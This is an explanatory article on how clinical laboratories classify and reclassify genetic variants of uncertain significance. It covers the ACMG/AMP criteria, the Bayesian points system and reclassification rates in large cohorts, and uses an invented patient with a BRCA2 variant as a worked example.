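# What clinical genetics learned from reclassifying variants of uncertain significance

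## What is a variant of uncertain significance?

A variant of uncertain significance (VUS) is a difference in a person's DNA whose effect on health is unknown when a laboratory reports it. Genetic testing laboratories sort variants into graded classes from disease-causing to harmless, and they classify a variant as uncertain when the evidence is not enough to place it toward either end. When more evidence comes in, sometimes years after the patient has received the result, the laboratory may change the class, which geneticists call reclassification. Uncertain results occur in tests for every kind of inherited disease, including hereditary cancers, heart conditions and rare childhood disorders.

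### Genes, variants and inherited risk

A gene is a length of DNA, and many genes are instructions for building proteins, molecules the body needs to function. Humans have about 19,900 protein-making genes, according to *What is a gene?*, a MedlinePlus page from the US National Library of Medicine. People normally inherit two copies of each gene, one from each parent.

In a genetic test, a laboratory reads the order of the chemical building blocks in a patient's DNA and compares it with a reference sequence, a standard version of the human genome. Any difference is a variant. A whole genome has about 3.5 million variants, of which about 600,000 are rare or new to science, according to *Reasons and Resolutions for Inconsistent Variant Interpretation*. Most variants don't affect health, according to MedlinePlus, so the laboratory has to pick out the occasional harmful one.

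Nonsense variants are usually easier to judge than missense variants. A nonsense variant puts a stop signal in the middle of the instructions for a protein, so the cell builds a shortened protein that often does not work. A missense variant, MedlinePlus explains, replaces one of the protein's building blocks (amino acids) with another. The protein is still full length, and the change may ruin it or make no difference. In *Rates and Classification of Variants of Uncertain Significance*, Chen, Facio and colleagues (2023) reviewed eight years of results from Invitae, a large commercial testing laboratory, and found that 86.6% of the uncertain variants were missense.

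The genes BRCA1 and BRCA2, which produce proteins that repair damaged DNA, are an example of what is at stake for patients. According to the National Cancer Institute's *BRCA Gene Changes*, more than 60% of women who inherit a harmful change in either gene develop breast cancer during their lives, compared with about 13% of women in general. Ovarian cancer develops in 39% to 58% of women with a harmful BRCA1 change and 13% to 29% of those with a harmful BRCA2 change, compared with 1.1% of women in general. Women who know they carry such a change can start screening earlier, take medication, or have their breasts or ovaries removed before cancer appears.

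These numbers also mean that many carriers never fall ill. Geneticists call the share of carriers who develop the disease penetrance, and describe it as reduced or incomplete when it is below 100%, as with BRCA1 and BRCA2. Penetrance is incomplete partly because a carrier usually has a working copy of the gene from the other parent, which protects a cell until that copy is also damaged or lost. Other genes, hormones, lifestyle and environment also affect the risk, so the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics (ACMG), the US professional body for the field, now describes inherited cancer risk as a continuum in its statement *Inherited Cancer Risk Continuum*.

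Because of incomplete penetrance, some people with a harmful variant stay healthy, which makes a variant harder to judge from the people who carry it. An unfamiliar BRCA2 variant in a healthy woman of seventy could still be harmful. Finding the variant in a woman with breast cancer does not prove it harmful, because breast cancer is common without any BRCA change and her cancer was probably the reason for the test.

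### The five classes

Laboratories used to describe their findings in their own terms, and the older word "mutation" led readers to assume that a change was harmful. *Standards and Guidelines for the Interpretation of Sequence Variants* (Richards, Aziz and colleagues, 2015), written for the ACMG and the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), recommended replacing "mutation" with "variant" plus one of five labels. These 2015 guidelines became the common standard. In a survey cited in *Is ‘likely pathogenic’ really 90% likely?*, 62 of 65 laboratories used the five classes.

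| Class | What the laboratory concludes |
|---|---|
| Pathogenic | The variant causes the disease, and there is ample evidence for it |
| Likely pathogenic | The variant probably causes the disease, with some doubt left |
| Uncertain significance (VUS) | The evidence is too thin to decide, or it points both ways |
| Likely benign | The variant probably does not cause the disease, with some doubt left |
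| Benign | The variant does not cause the disease, and there is ample evidence for it |

The guidelines divide a continuous range of significance into five labels. "Likely" means more than 90% certainty, so the uncertain class covers variants with a roughly 10% to 90% probability of causing disease. Two patients with the same uncertain label can therefore have very different probabilities that their variant causes disease. Some laboratories split the class into VUS-high, VUS-mid and VUS-low, according to how strongly the evidence suggests that a variant is pathogenic.

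Laboratories classify a variant in relation to a particular disease, and the class is not a diagnosis of the person who carries the variant. The same variant can be pathogenic for one disease and not for another. Some diseases appear only when both copies of a gene are faulty, and laboratories call a variant that causes such a disease pathogenic even though a person with a single copy of it stays well. A patient with a VUS may also have an inherited disease caused by a fault in a gene that the test did not cover.

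### The people and the two institutions

A physician or genetic counsellor (a health professional trained to explain inherited risk) usually orders the test for a patient. The laboratory reads the patient's DNA, classifies the variants it finds and sends a report to the clinician. Relatives are involved whether or not they have asked to be, because they may carry the same variant and their DNA and medical histories can help determine what it does.

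Laboratories post their classifications in ClinVar, a free public archive run by the National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The full archive opened in April 2013. In July 2026, NCBI's *ClinVar* page listed 4,530,732 variants and 6,905,758 submissions, from 3,441 submitters in 97 countries. ClinVar records what submitters have concluded, and according to NCBI's *What is ClinVar?*, its staff neither curate the content nor change a classification on their own initiative. If two laboratories disagree, the archive displays both classifications and marks the conflict. When a laboratory revises its entry, the earlier version stays available, so readers can follow a variant's history.

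The Clinical Genome Resource (ClinGen), an NIH-funded consortium, judges the evidence. Its expert panels adapt the 2015 guidelines to particular genes and use them to classify difficult variants and resolve conflicts in ClinVar. In a ClinGen talk, Riggs (2026) counted 76 such panels in April 2026, 40 of them with full approval. The work is slow. *ClinGen API platform for classification of human genetic variants* (Shah, Farris and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panels had published classifications for 10,527 variants by June 2025. That is roughly one for every 430 variants in ClinVar a year later. For nearly all the others, the only opinions on record are the submitters'.

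### Why nobody can check the result at the time

The natural way to check a variant is to see whether other people who have it also have the disease, but often no other carriers are known. Mighton, Abu-El-Haija and colleagues (2026), in *Points to consider for the reporting of variants of uncertain significance*, an ACMG statement, report that 78% of the more than 4 million unique variants in ClinVar in January 2026 had only one submitting laboratory. They infer that most of these variants have probably been seen in only one person. This is plausible but goes slightly beyond the count, because a large laboratory can find the same variant in several patients and still be its only submitter. In the Invitae data, each uncertain variant was found 2.9 times on average (1,368,493 findings of 475,284 distinct variants). Even so, three carriers are far too few to measure a variant's risk when some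 carriers of harmful variants stay healthy and many people without them get the disease.

Databases of the general population help laboratories identify benign variants. A variant that is common in them is unlikely to cause a rare, severe disease, and a laboratory can often call it benign on that ground alone. But these databases hold mostly DNA from people of European descent. A variant that is common in another population may be missing from them, so the laboratory cannot tell that it is common.

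Gathering other evidence takes time. A laboratory can test the patient's parents to see whether the variant is new in the child, track it through the family, or ask researchers to measure its effect on the protein. This work may require willing relatives, an experiment, or a detailed account of the patient's symptoms, which are rarely available when the laboratory issues its report. Chen and colleagues say laboratories do not consistently receive detailed accounts of symptoms. Mighton and colleagues add that for a variant unique to one family, gathering evidence may be possible only if the laboratory reports it. Laboratories therefore report uncertain results to patients with symptoms partly so that someone can begin to resolve them.

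### How common uncertain results are

The Invitae study is the best guide to the scale. It covers 1,689,845 people whom clinicians referred for testing between September 2014 and September 2022, most of them for panels, which read many genes at once. The tests covered an average of 78.6 genes per person. At least one VUS turned up in 692,227 people (41.0%), and the most in any one person was 63. For 535,385 people, 31.7% of everyone tested, uncertain variants were the only finding, so they received neither a diagnosis nor an all-clear.

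Larger gene panels left a larger share of people with only uncertain results, while the share who received a diagnosis stayed below 20% at every panel size. The frequency of uncertain results also varies with ancestry. Chen and colleagues found an average of one VUS for about every 71 genes tested in Ashkenazi Jewish patients and about every 46 in Pacific Islanders. White patients had fewer uncertain results per gene than every other group except Ashkenazi Jewish and Hispanic patients, as one would expect from databases that hold mostly European DNA.

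These figures come from one company and from people with a reason to be tested, so they do not give the rate for the general population. Mighton and colleagues cite a lower figure, with a VUS in roughly 33% of panel reports. The share of people who had ever received an uncertain result must be higher than 41.0%, because Chen and colleagues counted only variants that were still uncertain at the time of their analysis and left out those the laboratory had already reclassified.

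The build-up of data has not shrunk the uncertain share of the archive either. *ClinVar Database Evolution and Impact on Potential Pathogenic Germline Variant Reporting* compared ClinVar's entries for 24 cancer genes in March 2022 and March 2024. The number of classified variants grew by 52%, but the uncertain share barely changed, from 77.4% to 77.1%. The comparison accepted a variant as pathogenic only if at least two submitters or an expert panel had classified it that way. This strict rule may inflate the uncertain share, but it was the same in both years. Laboratories were resolving old variants, but new ones arrived about as fast.

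### One result from sample to revision

Joan, an invented patient, is 46 and has just learned that she has breast cancer. Her aunt had ovarian cancer. The National Cancer Institute lists both breast cancer at 50 or younger and a family history of ovarian cancer as reasons to consider genetic testing, so Joan's genetic counsellor orders a panel test of 47 genes. Joan gives a blood sample, though saliva would also work, because an inherited variant is present in every cell of the body.

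The laboratory finds one variant, a missense change in BRCA2, that it cannot classify as benign or pathogenic. The variant is not in the population databases or ClinVar, and no case has been published. Software predictions of the amino acid change's effect point slightly towards harm, but this evidence is too weak to settle the question, so the laboratory classifies the variant as a VUS. Because Joan has the disease that the gene can cause, the laboratory includes the variant in her report, with a suggestion that her relatives also give samples. It also submits the classification to ClinVar.

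Her counsellor now has to explain a result that should change very little. The National Cancer Institute advises clinicians to manage a patient's cancer risk by family history and other known factors until the variant is reclassified. Joan may get closer follow-up because of her aunt, but the variant is not a reason to remove her ovaries, since the operation is irreversible and the variant may well be harmless. Joan's sister asks whether she should be tested for it. If the variant were known to be harmful, a negative test would show that the sister had not inherited the family's extra risk. While its effect is unknown, neither a positive nor a negative result would help estimate her chances of cancer.

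For three years Joan sees no change. Meanwhile another laboratory finds the same variant in two elderly women who have never had cancer. A research group also runs a functional assay, a laboratory experiment that tests what a variant does to the gene's product, and finds that the altered protein repairs DNA normally. Joan's laboratory then re-evaluates the variant, meaning it goes through the evidence again, and downgrades it to likely benign. Most uncertain variants that change class are downgraded, but few change class at all. At Invitae, 7.3% did so during the eight years of the study. If the evidence had pointed the other way, the laboratory would have upgraded the variant to likely pathogenic, and the operation, the choice of cancer drugs and the sister's test would all have had to be considered.

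The laboratory issues an amended report with the variant's new class and sends it to the counsellor who ordered the test, but she has since left the clinic. *SYNGAP1 Syndrome and the Brain Gene Registry* describes how patients with a VUS may become unreachable when the physician who referred them is no longer involved in their care. Someone has to recontact Joan to tell her that an old result has changed. The laboratory may never have dealt with her directly, and her new clinicians may not know that the amended report exists.

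## How is incomplete evidence turned into a classification?

Joan's laboratory had two facts about her BRCA2 variant. It was missing from the population databases, and software predictions leaned slightly towards harm. A laboratory matches each fact like these to a criterion in the 2015 guidelines, decides how heavily it counts, and combines the results under fixed rules to place the variant in one of the five classes. Researchers later found that a probability calculation fits most of those rules, which lets laboratories add up points instead. The draft successor to the guidelines, SVC v4.0, uses this points system.

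### The 28 criteria

The 2015 guidelines (Richards et al.) started from existing practice. Eleven laboratories shared their methods, and a working group distilled these into criteria, tested them for several weeks and asked other laboratories for comments. The guidelines contain 16 criteria for calling a variant pathogenic and 12 for calling it benign, each with a set strength as evidence. The table gives the main ones.

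| Strength | Evidence that a variant is pathogenic | Evidence that a variant is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone | None | The variant's frequency in a population database is above 5% |
| Very strong | It destroys the gene's product, in a gene where such a loss causes the disease | None |
| Strong | It causes the same amino acid change as a known pathogenic variant; it is new in a patient whose confirmed parents lack it; an established functional assay shows damage; it is much more common in patients than in other people | It is too common for so rare a disease; a healthy adult has it, although the disease should always appear early; an established functional assay shows no damage; relatives with the disease lack it |
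| Moderate | Population databases do not contain it; it lies in a critical part of the protein; a different change at the same amino acid is pathogenic | None |
| Supporting | Relatives with the disease share it; software predicts damage; the patient's symptoms fit only one genetic cause | Software predicts no effect; the patient's disease has another genetic cause |

The guidelines then list the combinations of criteria that are enough for each class. Two strong pathogenic criteria make a variant pathogenic, while one strong and one moderate make it likely pathogenic. Two strong benign criteria make it benign, and two supporting ones make it likely benign. If a variant meets none of the combinations, or has contradictory evidence, it stays uncertain. Joan's variant has one moderate criterion (its absence from the databases) and one supporting criterion (the software), which together don't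 meet any of the combinations.

Laboratories may raise or lower the strength of a criterion when the facts warrant it. A variant that scrambles a protein partway through normally counts as very strong evidence that it causes disease, because the cell tends to destroy the faulty message and produce no protein. Near the end of a gene, the cell may not destroy the message and may still produce most of the protein. Eldomery, Maciaszek and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Bayesian Classification Framework on the Variant Classification of Hereditary Cancer*, counted such a variant in the last section of BRCA2 as only strong evidence.

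Richards and colleagues described the 90% certainty meant by "likely" as arbitrary. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had recommended 95%, but the working group chose the lower figure because it believed that clinicians and patients would tolerate a slightly higher chance of error.

### The probability behind the rules

At a workshop in November 2013, the working group presented two versions of the scheme, one of which assigned points to each criterion. Most respondents preferred the point system, but the group rejected it because exact numbers would imply a quantitative understanding of the evidence that nobody had.

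In *Modeling the ACMG/AMP Variant Classification Guidelines as a Bayesian Classification Framework*, Tavtigian, Greenblatt and colleagues showed that the 2015 rules already behaved much like a points system. This surprised them because the committee that wrote the rules had not considered Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability. Bayes' rule starts from a prior, the probability before anyone looks at the evidence, and multiplies the odds by a factor for each piece of evidence. The result is the posterior, the probability after the evidence.

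Tavtigian and colleagues noticed that, in the combining rules, one criterion of a given strength can usually replace two of the next weaker strength. Since odds multiply, each strength must multiply the odds by the square of the next weaker strength's factor. The size of these factors depends on the prior probability that a variant is pathogenic, which they set at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Likely pathogenic begins at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by 81. The weakest combinations that reach this class, such as one strong criterion (four-eighths of a very strong one) and one moderate criterion (two-eighths), add up to six-eighths of a very strong criterion. A very strong criterion must therefore multiply the odds by about 350, because 350 to the power of 6/8 is about 81. A strong criterion multiplies them by 18.7, a moderate one by 4.3 and a supporting one by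 2.08. Benign evidence divides the odds by the same factors.

*Fitting a naturally scaled point system to the ACMG/AMP variant classification guidelines* (2020) turned the multiplication into a sum. A supporting criterion earns 1 point, a moderate one 2, a strong one 4 and a very strong one 8, with minus signs for benign evidence. Two formulas convert the total into a probability:

odds = 350^(points / 8)

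posterior = odds × prior / ((odds − 1) × prior + 1)

Each point roughly doubles the odds that a variant is pathogenic, and six points raise the probability from 10% to 90%. The formulas leave out the stand-alone criterion because it determines the classification regardless of other evidence.

The table shows what the totals mean with a prior of 10%. The 2020 cut-offs are the ones used in *Genetic determinants of testicular sperm extraction outcomes*, a study of male infertility. The cut-offs of the SVC v4.0 draft come from 2026 slides by Andreas Laner, a geneticist in Munich (Laner, in *The ACMG/AMP Recommendations for Variant Classification*). The subclasses come from a pilot of the draft.

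| Points | Probability of being pathogenic | Class under the 2020 cut-offs | Class in the SVC v4.0 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 99.4% or more | Pathogenic | Pathogenic |
| 6 to 9 | 90% to 98.8% | Likely pathogenic | Likely pathogenic |
| 4 to 5 | 68% to 81% | VUS | VUS-high |
| 2 to 3 | 32% to 50% | VUS | VUS-mid |
| 0 to 1 | 10% to 19% | VUS | VUS-low |
| −1 to −3 | 5% to 1.2% | Likely benign | Likely benign |
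| −4 to −6 | 0.6% to 0.14% | Likely benign | Benign |
| −7 or lower | 0.07% or less | Benign | Benign |

The draft differs from the 2020 scale on the benign side because it defines "benign" differently. The 2015 guidelines gave no probability of pathogenicity for that class, and Tavtigian and colleagues assumed less than 0.1%. The draft allows up to 1%, which matches the 99% required for the pathogenic class. A variant reaches that 1% at −4 points. The British guidelines, *ACGS Best Practice Guidelines for Variant Classification in Rare Disease 2024* (Durkie, Cassidy and colleagues, 2024), start the benign class at −6.

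The probabilities are less exact than they look. Tavtigian and colleagues chose the figure of 350, along with the prior, from many pairs of values that reproduce most of the 2015 rules. They did not get it by counting how often variants with very strong evidence turn out to cause disease. Their result is good evidence that the rules are consistent with one another, but only follow-up can show whether nine in ten variants with 6 points cause disease.

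### Joan's variant in points

Joan's variant gets 2 points for being absent from the databases and 1 for the software predictions. Three points multiply the odds that it is pathogenic by about 9, from 1:9 to about even, or a probability of about 50%. A result from an established functional assay is strong evidence, worth 4 points toward pathogenic or benign. The altered protein worked normally in the assay, so the total is −1 point, the probability is about 5%, and the variant is likely benign. If the assay had shown damage, the total would have been 7 points, the probability about 95%, and the variant likely pathogenic.

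The two elderly carriers who never had cancer add nothing to this total. The 2015 criterion for healthy carriers applies only to diseases that every carrier develops early, and many people with a harmful BRCA2 variant never get cancer.

The total also depends on how the laboratory weighs a variant's absence from the databases. Most rare variants are harmless, so absence is weak evidence of harm, and many laboratories now follow ClinGen in counting it as supporting rather than moderate evidence. Joan's variant would then start at 2 points, or 32%. A damaging assay result would raise it to 6 points, at the 90% threshold, and a normal result would lower it to −2, or 2.5%. The variant's class after the assay is the same under either weighting, but the probability her counsellor might have quoted before the assay falls from one in two to one in three.

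Read literally, the 2015 combining rules would still classify the variant as uncertain after the assay, because it has evidence both for and against pathogenicity. The guidelines assign contradictory evidence to uncertain significance and set no limit on how unequal the two sides may be.

### Where the points and the 2015 rules disagree

Tavtigian and colleagues found that two of the 18 combining rules do not fit the formula. Two strong criteria are enough for pathogenic under the 2015 rules, but they come to 8 points, or a 97.5% probability, which is only likely pathogenic. One very strong and one moderate criterion come to 10 points, or 99.4%, but the 2015 rules call this likely pathogenic. The first mismatch worried them more because they thought overstating a variant's harm was more dangerous than understating it.

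Mixed evidence matters more in practice. Two strong criteria for pathogenic and one strong criterion for benign add up to 4 points, or a 68% probability that the variant is pathogenic, so it stays uncertain under both the 2015 rules and the point system. But a single weak item of benign evidence should not cancel strong evidence of harm. Eldomery and colleagues had such a case in CHEK2, another cancer gene. A functional assay and a comparison of patients with other people each added 4 points for harm, and a software prediction subtracted 1. The variant was uncertain under the 2015 rules, but its total of 7 points made it likely pathogenic.

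Eldomery and colleagues classified 2,376 variants from 721 children with cancer under both the 2015 rules and the points system, using the same evidence each time. The two schemes disagreed on 559 variants (23.5%). The share classified as uncertain was 36% under the 2015 rules and 15% under the points system. Of the 506 variants that left the uncertain class, 491 moved to benign or likely benign and 15 to pathogenic or likely pathogenic. The points system requires less evidence to call a variant likely benign.

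The choice of scheme matters less when there is plenty of evidence. *Assessing Allele Frequency Information* applied the points to 6,606 variants that ClinGen's expert panels had already classified, and changed the class of 299 (4.5%). Expert panels tend to work on variants with a substantial record. Gene panel tests in children mostly find variants with one or two weak pieces of evidence, where a single point can decide the class.

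### Is 10% the right starting point?

Tavtigian and colleagues gave three reasons for setting the prior at 10%. A panel test typically finds around ten variants in relevant genes, of which perhaps one is harmful. Earlier measurements for missense and similar variants in BRCA1 and BRCA2 were also about 10%. And under the 2015 guidelines, a variant with no evidence is classified as uncertain, which implies a prior between 10% and 90%. With their other assumptions, the formula reproduces the rules only for priors from 10% to 32%, so they chose the lowest value in that range.

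Later estimates of the prior are lower. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* cites an estimate that 4.41% of the rare missense variants in disease genes are pathogenic. With this prior, a variant with no evidence would already count as likely benign. Joan's variant, with a damaging assay result and 7 points, would reach only an 89% probability of being pathogenic and stay uncertain.

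The 4.41% comes from a population database, while the 10% describes variants that laboratories find in people with a reason to be tested, among whom harmful variants should be more common. Neither figure suits every gene, since some genes tolerate almost any change and others very few. The prior also varies between patients, but Durkie and colleagues point out that a laboratory often lacks the information to judge how likely a patient is to have a harmful variant in a particular gene, unless the clinician suspects one specific disease.

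There is a good argument for leaving the patient's symptoms out of the prior. Richards and colleagues wanted each variant to have one class, whoever carries it. If the prior rose with each patient's symptoms, the same variant could be likely pathogenic in one report and uncertain in another. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration* avoids this problem by using a prior for each gene. The points scale can't do this in its present form because it is fixed to a narrow range of priors, as *Fitting a naturally scaled point system* acknowledges.

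### Counting the same evidence twice

The formula multiplies the odds from each piece of evidence, which is correct only if the pieces are independent. If a laboratory counts two strong criteria that rest on the same patients, the variant gets 8 points and a 97.5% probability of being pathogenic. Counting those patients once gives it 4 points and a 68% probability, so it remains a variant of uncertain significance.

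Laboratories can easily count the same evidence twice. Richards and colleagues warned that the literature often describes the same patients and relatives more than once. They also allowed laboratories to count prediction software only once per variant, because the programs rely on much the same information. Similarly, Laner says a laboratory should not award points because a variant destroys the gene's product and then award more for an experiment that confirms the loss.

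One criterion in the 2015 guidelines could lead to double counting. It gave supporting weight to a "reputable source" calling a variant pathogenic when the laboratory could not see the evidence. The source may have used the same published cases that the laboratory was already counting. Laner now treats the criterion as invalid and advises laboratories never to adopt a classification without looking for the evidence behind it.

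Capping the total from related evidence limits double counting. *OtoVCE*, which uses a language model to classify hearing-loss variants, assumes that pieces of evidence are independent and relies on a cap for software predictions. Caps are crude because they treat all overlap alike, but laboratories rarely have the data to measure how much two kinds of evidence overlap.

The formula also gives every strong criterion the same weight, whether it comes from an assay, a family study or a comparison of patients with other people. Tavtigian and colleagues called this a reasonable simplification that may be wrong. Researchers can test it one kind of evidence at a time, as *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification* did by converting prediction programs' scores into odds.

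### One point is enough for likely benign

With a prior probability of pathogenicity of 10%, a variant with no evidence lies on the border between uncertain and likely benign. It needs six points to become likely pathogenic, but a single point against it makes it likely benign. Eldomery and colleagues found that 289 of the variants left uncertain by the 2015 rules (12% of all variants) became likely benign with a total of −1. For 283 of them, the laboratory had counted a software prediction of no effect. Richards and colleagues, who wrote the 2015 rules, had required two supporting criteria for likely benign and had advised against relying on software predictions alone.

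Many specialists are uneasy about classifying a variant as likely benign on a single point. Eldomery's own laboratory had reported 292 of the 321 variants with −1 point as uncertain, although their points made them likely benign. In *Piloting the Forthcoming ACMG/AMP/CAP/ClinGen Standards for Sequence Variant Classification*, Biesecker, Harrison and colleagues asked curators whether they agreed with the classes that the draft rules produced. For a missense variant with −1 point from predictive data alone, 42% rejected "likely benign". Three of the four variants with the most disagreement were likely benign on a single point.

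By the formula, the curators are wrong to object to calling a variant at −1 point likely benign. It has a 5% probability of being pathogenic, while a variant at 6 points has a 10% probability of being benign, and nobody objects to calling that one likely pathogenic. But the result depends on the prior, which is the least certain number in the calculation. If the true prior for a gene is 20%, a variant at −1 has an 11% probability of being pathogenic and belongs in the uncertain class. A second point of benign evidence lowers the probability to 5.5%, whereas one point leaves almost no room for error in the prior.

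Others have kept the points but changed the rule for turning them into a classification. The British rule, from Durkie and colleagues, requires at least two criteria before a variant can leave the uncertain class in either direction, unless the variant is very common. *Precision screening facilitates clinical classification of BRCA2-PALB2 binding variants*, a study of one part of the BRCA2 protein, keeps variants with −1 point in the uncertain class. The British rule is probably better, because it also stops a single very strong criterion, worth 8 points, from making a variant likely pathogenic on its own.

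### Splitting the uncertain class

On the points scale, the uncertain class runs from 0 to 5, and the odds that a variant is harmful are 39 times as great at 5 points as at 0. The 2015 guidelines allowed laboratories to subdivide the class but did not explain how.

Mighton and colleagues leave the exact limits of VUS-low, VUS-mid and VUS-high to SVC v4.0. In the pilot by Biesecker and colleagues, VUS-low covered totals of 0 and 1, and VUS-high covered 4 and 5. None of the 30 pilot variants had an expected total of 2 or 3, so the VUS-mid range is inferred from the gap between the other two.

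These limits put most uncertain variants at the low end of the points scale. Eldomery and colleagues list point totals for 315 missense variants that were uncertain both in the laboratory's reports and on the points scale. Of these, 250 had 0 or 1 point, 60 had 2 or 3, and only 5 had 4 or 5.

Some laboratories have used subclasses for more than a decade, but with different definitions. *Distinct rates of VUS reclassification are observed when subclassifying VUS* (Bennett, Karbassi and colleagues, 2024) compared four of these laboratories and found that no VUS-low variant later became pathogenic or likely pathogenic. That is encouraging for the draft, but the result does not carry over directly because the draft's VUS-low is a broader group. The four laboratories put a variant in VUS-low if the evidence suggested it was benign, and in VUS-mid if there was no evidence or the evidence was evenly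 balanced. In the draft, a variant with no evidence has 0 points and is VUS-low. A variant with strong but balanced evidence on both sides is also VUS-low, although a single mistake in that evidence could change its score a lot.

### SVC v4.0 in 2026

ACMG, AMP, the College of American Pathologists and ClinGen are writing SVC v4.0 together. The draft keeps the five classes but replaces the combining rules with points, so laboratories can add up evidence for and against pathogenicity. ACMG (2025) describes two main kinds of evidence, one from observations of people and one from predictions and experiments. Decision trees guide laboratories through the second kind. Laner notes that the 2015 guidelines listed caveats for nonsense variants without explaining how to handle them, while the draft takes laboratories through them step by step. Under the draft, laboratories would also consider how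 strong the evidence is that the gene causes the disease.

The draft also limits how much any one kind of evidence can contribute. ClinGen's *ACMGv4 Variant Pathogenicity Profile*, a technical description of the scoring, gives the example of a variant that causes inherited hearing loss. Affected patients contribute 5.5 points, capped at 5. Evidence that the patients' condition points specifically to this gene adds 4, and functional data add 7. The total is 16 points, well above the 10 needed to classify a variant as pathogenic.

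Functional and predictive data can therefore each count for more than the 4 points of a strong criterion. In the pilot, one missense variant reached 8 points and was classified as likely pathogenic on predictive data alone. "Predictive" here may cover more than software scores, since the draft also has laboratories compare a variant with others whose effects are already clear. Even so, this is a marked change from 2015, when prediction programs could earn at most one supporting criterion, however many of them agreed.

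ClinGen launched a calculator for the pilot in April 2025. Biesecker and colleagues expected the third phase, which is open to everyone, to begin in March 2026. ClinGen took the calculator offline in June, and the third phase began on 14 July, according to ClinGen's *v4 Pilot Calculator UI News* (2026). ClinGen then updated the calculator ten times in ten days. The updates changed how it scores variants that affect splicing (the step in which a cell cuts and joins a gene's message), but the update notes list no change to the cut-offs.

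One July change affects the cut-offs indirectly. The draft allows fractions of a point, and ClinGen no longer rounds to zero. The whole-number cut-offs in Laner's slides don't show how to classify a variant with −0.5 points. Its probability of being pathogenic is about 7%, which would make it likely benign, but with only half the amount of evidence that curators had already found insufficient. The calculator's start page still labels the standard a draft, and ClinGen does not intend the tool for clinical use.

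## How often do classifications change, and in which direction?

A variant's classification changes only when someone reviews it again, with new evidence or under new rules. In two of the largest cohorts, about 7% of distinct uncertain variants changed class during the study years, most of them to benign or likely benign. In one of these cohorts, the share that changed class is 25% when counted by patients' results instead of by distinct variants. An Ontario laboratory changed the class of about 30% of the variants it re-evaluated. Downgrades are clearly more common than upgrades in cancer genes, but not in every field of medicine.

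### Three large cohorts

UT Southwestern's *Genetic testing* (2018) announces a study by Jacqueline Mersch, a genetic counsellor, and her colleagues at the university. They studied results for 1.45 million people whom Myriad Genetics, a commercial laboratory in Utah, tested for inherited cancer risk between 2006 and 2016. Of these patients, 95.6% were women, and more than half had already had cancer. Myriad sent out 1.67 million initial reports and later 59,955 amended ones because a variant's class had changed, or about one amended report for every 28 initial ones.

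These reports contained 44,777 distinct variants, 26,670 of them uncertain. Myriad reclassified 2,048 of the uncertain variants (7.7%). It downgraded 1,867 of these (91.2%) to benign or likely benign and upgraded 178 (8.7%) to pathogenic or likely pathogenic. Out of every 1,000 uncertain variants, about 923 stayed uncertain, 70 were downgraded and 7 were upgraded.

The Invitae cohort covers a wider range of diseases, including heart, eye, nerve and metabolic conditions as well as cancer. Chen and colleagues counted 512,983 distinct variants that Invitae had classified as uncertain at any time during the eight years. Invitae reclassified 37,699 of them (7.3%), downgrading 30,239 (80.2% of those reclassified) and upgrading 7,460. That is about 15 upgrades for every 1,000 uncertain variants, twice Myriad's rate.

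Hahn, Mighton and colleagues (2024), in *Variant classification changes over time in the clinical molecular diagnostic laboratory setting*, followed 8,075 distinct variants from patients of hereditary cancer clinics in Ontario, sampled between January 2012 and April 2022. The classification changed for 578 variants (7.2%). Many of these changes meant little to a patient, such as a change from likely pathogenic to pathogenic. In 351 cases the variant made a more important move between three groups, which were benign or likely benign, uncertain, and pathogenic or likely pathogenic. By the end, 336 variants were in a different group from the one they started in, so about 15 had apparently changed groups and then returned. Among the uncertain variants that changed, 233 (84.7%) moved to benign or likely benign.

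The figures of 7.7%, 7.3% and 7.2% are close partly by coincidence. The denominator of the Ontario figure includes variants of every class, and pathogenic and benign variants change class less often than uncertain ones.

The share of reclassified variants that were upgraded, about 9% at Myriad and 20% at Invitae, is not a reliable estimate of how many uncertain variants are harmful, even though it is broadly consistent with the points system's starting probability of 10%. The variants that change class are a poor sample of the ones that don't. A laboratory can quickly clear a common variant, while a harmful one that exists in a single family may stay uncertain for decades.

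### Counting variants or counting results

UT Southwestern publicised a figure of nearly 25%, not 7.7%, for the share of variants of uncertain significance that laboratories had reclassified. ADLM's *The Case for Reanalyzing Variant Calls*, a news item for laboratory professionals, repeated "nearly one-quarter". The exact figure, 24.9%, is correct, but it counts results rather than variants. Myriad had reported an uncertain variant to a patient 184,327 times, and in 46,890 of those cases the variant later changed class.

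The two percentages differ because the variants that changed class were found in more patients, on average, than those that stayed uncertain. The 2,048 variants that changed class account for 46,890 of the uncertain results (a quarter of them), or about 23 patients each. The 24,622 that stayed uncertain account for the other 137,437 results, or about 5.6 patients each.

Common variants resolve sooner partly because each new carrier adds a medical history and perhaps relatives to study. Laboratories also have more occasions to review them. According to *Is 'likely pathogenic' really 90% likely?*, most laboratories re-evaluate a variant when they find it in another patient, when a clinician asks, or when new guidelines come out, so a variant that never turns up again may never be reviewed.

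A laboratory director planning next year's workload needs the share of variants, while a counsellor who wants to know how many of her past patients will have a changed result needs the share of results. Joan's variant was missing from the population databases and from ClinVar when her laboratory reported it, so 25% would have been much too high an estimate for her. Even 7.7% was probably high, since that average includes variants with dozens of carriers.

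A rough version of the same calculation is possible for Invitae, where downgrades affected 149,987 patients and upgrades affected 17,206. Another 1,368,493 findings were still uncertain at the end, which suggests that at least 11% of uncertain results changed, compared with 7.3% of variants. The gap is narrower than at Myriad, as one would expect, because Invitae spreads its tests over many more genes and so finds the same variant less often (about three times on average, compared with seven at Myriad).

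The proportion of downgrades also depends on whether variants or patients are counted. At Invitae, 80% of reclassified variants were downgraded, but about 90% of patients with a changed result had a downgrade. This is because downgraded variants had an average of about five carriers each, while upgraded ones had just over two.

In the study that Hahn, a researcher in this field, summarizes on a journal's blog, the final result was significantly different for 4.2% of all 8,075 variants. Hahn's short summary mistakenly gives the figure as 58.1% of variants, which is the share of the 578 variants that had changed at all.

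### How long a change takes

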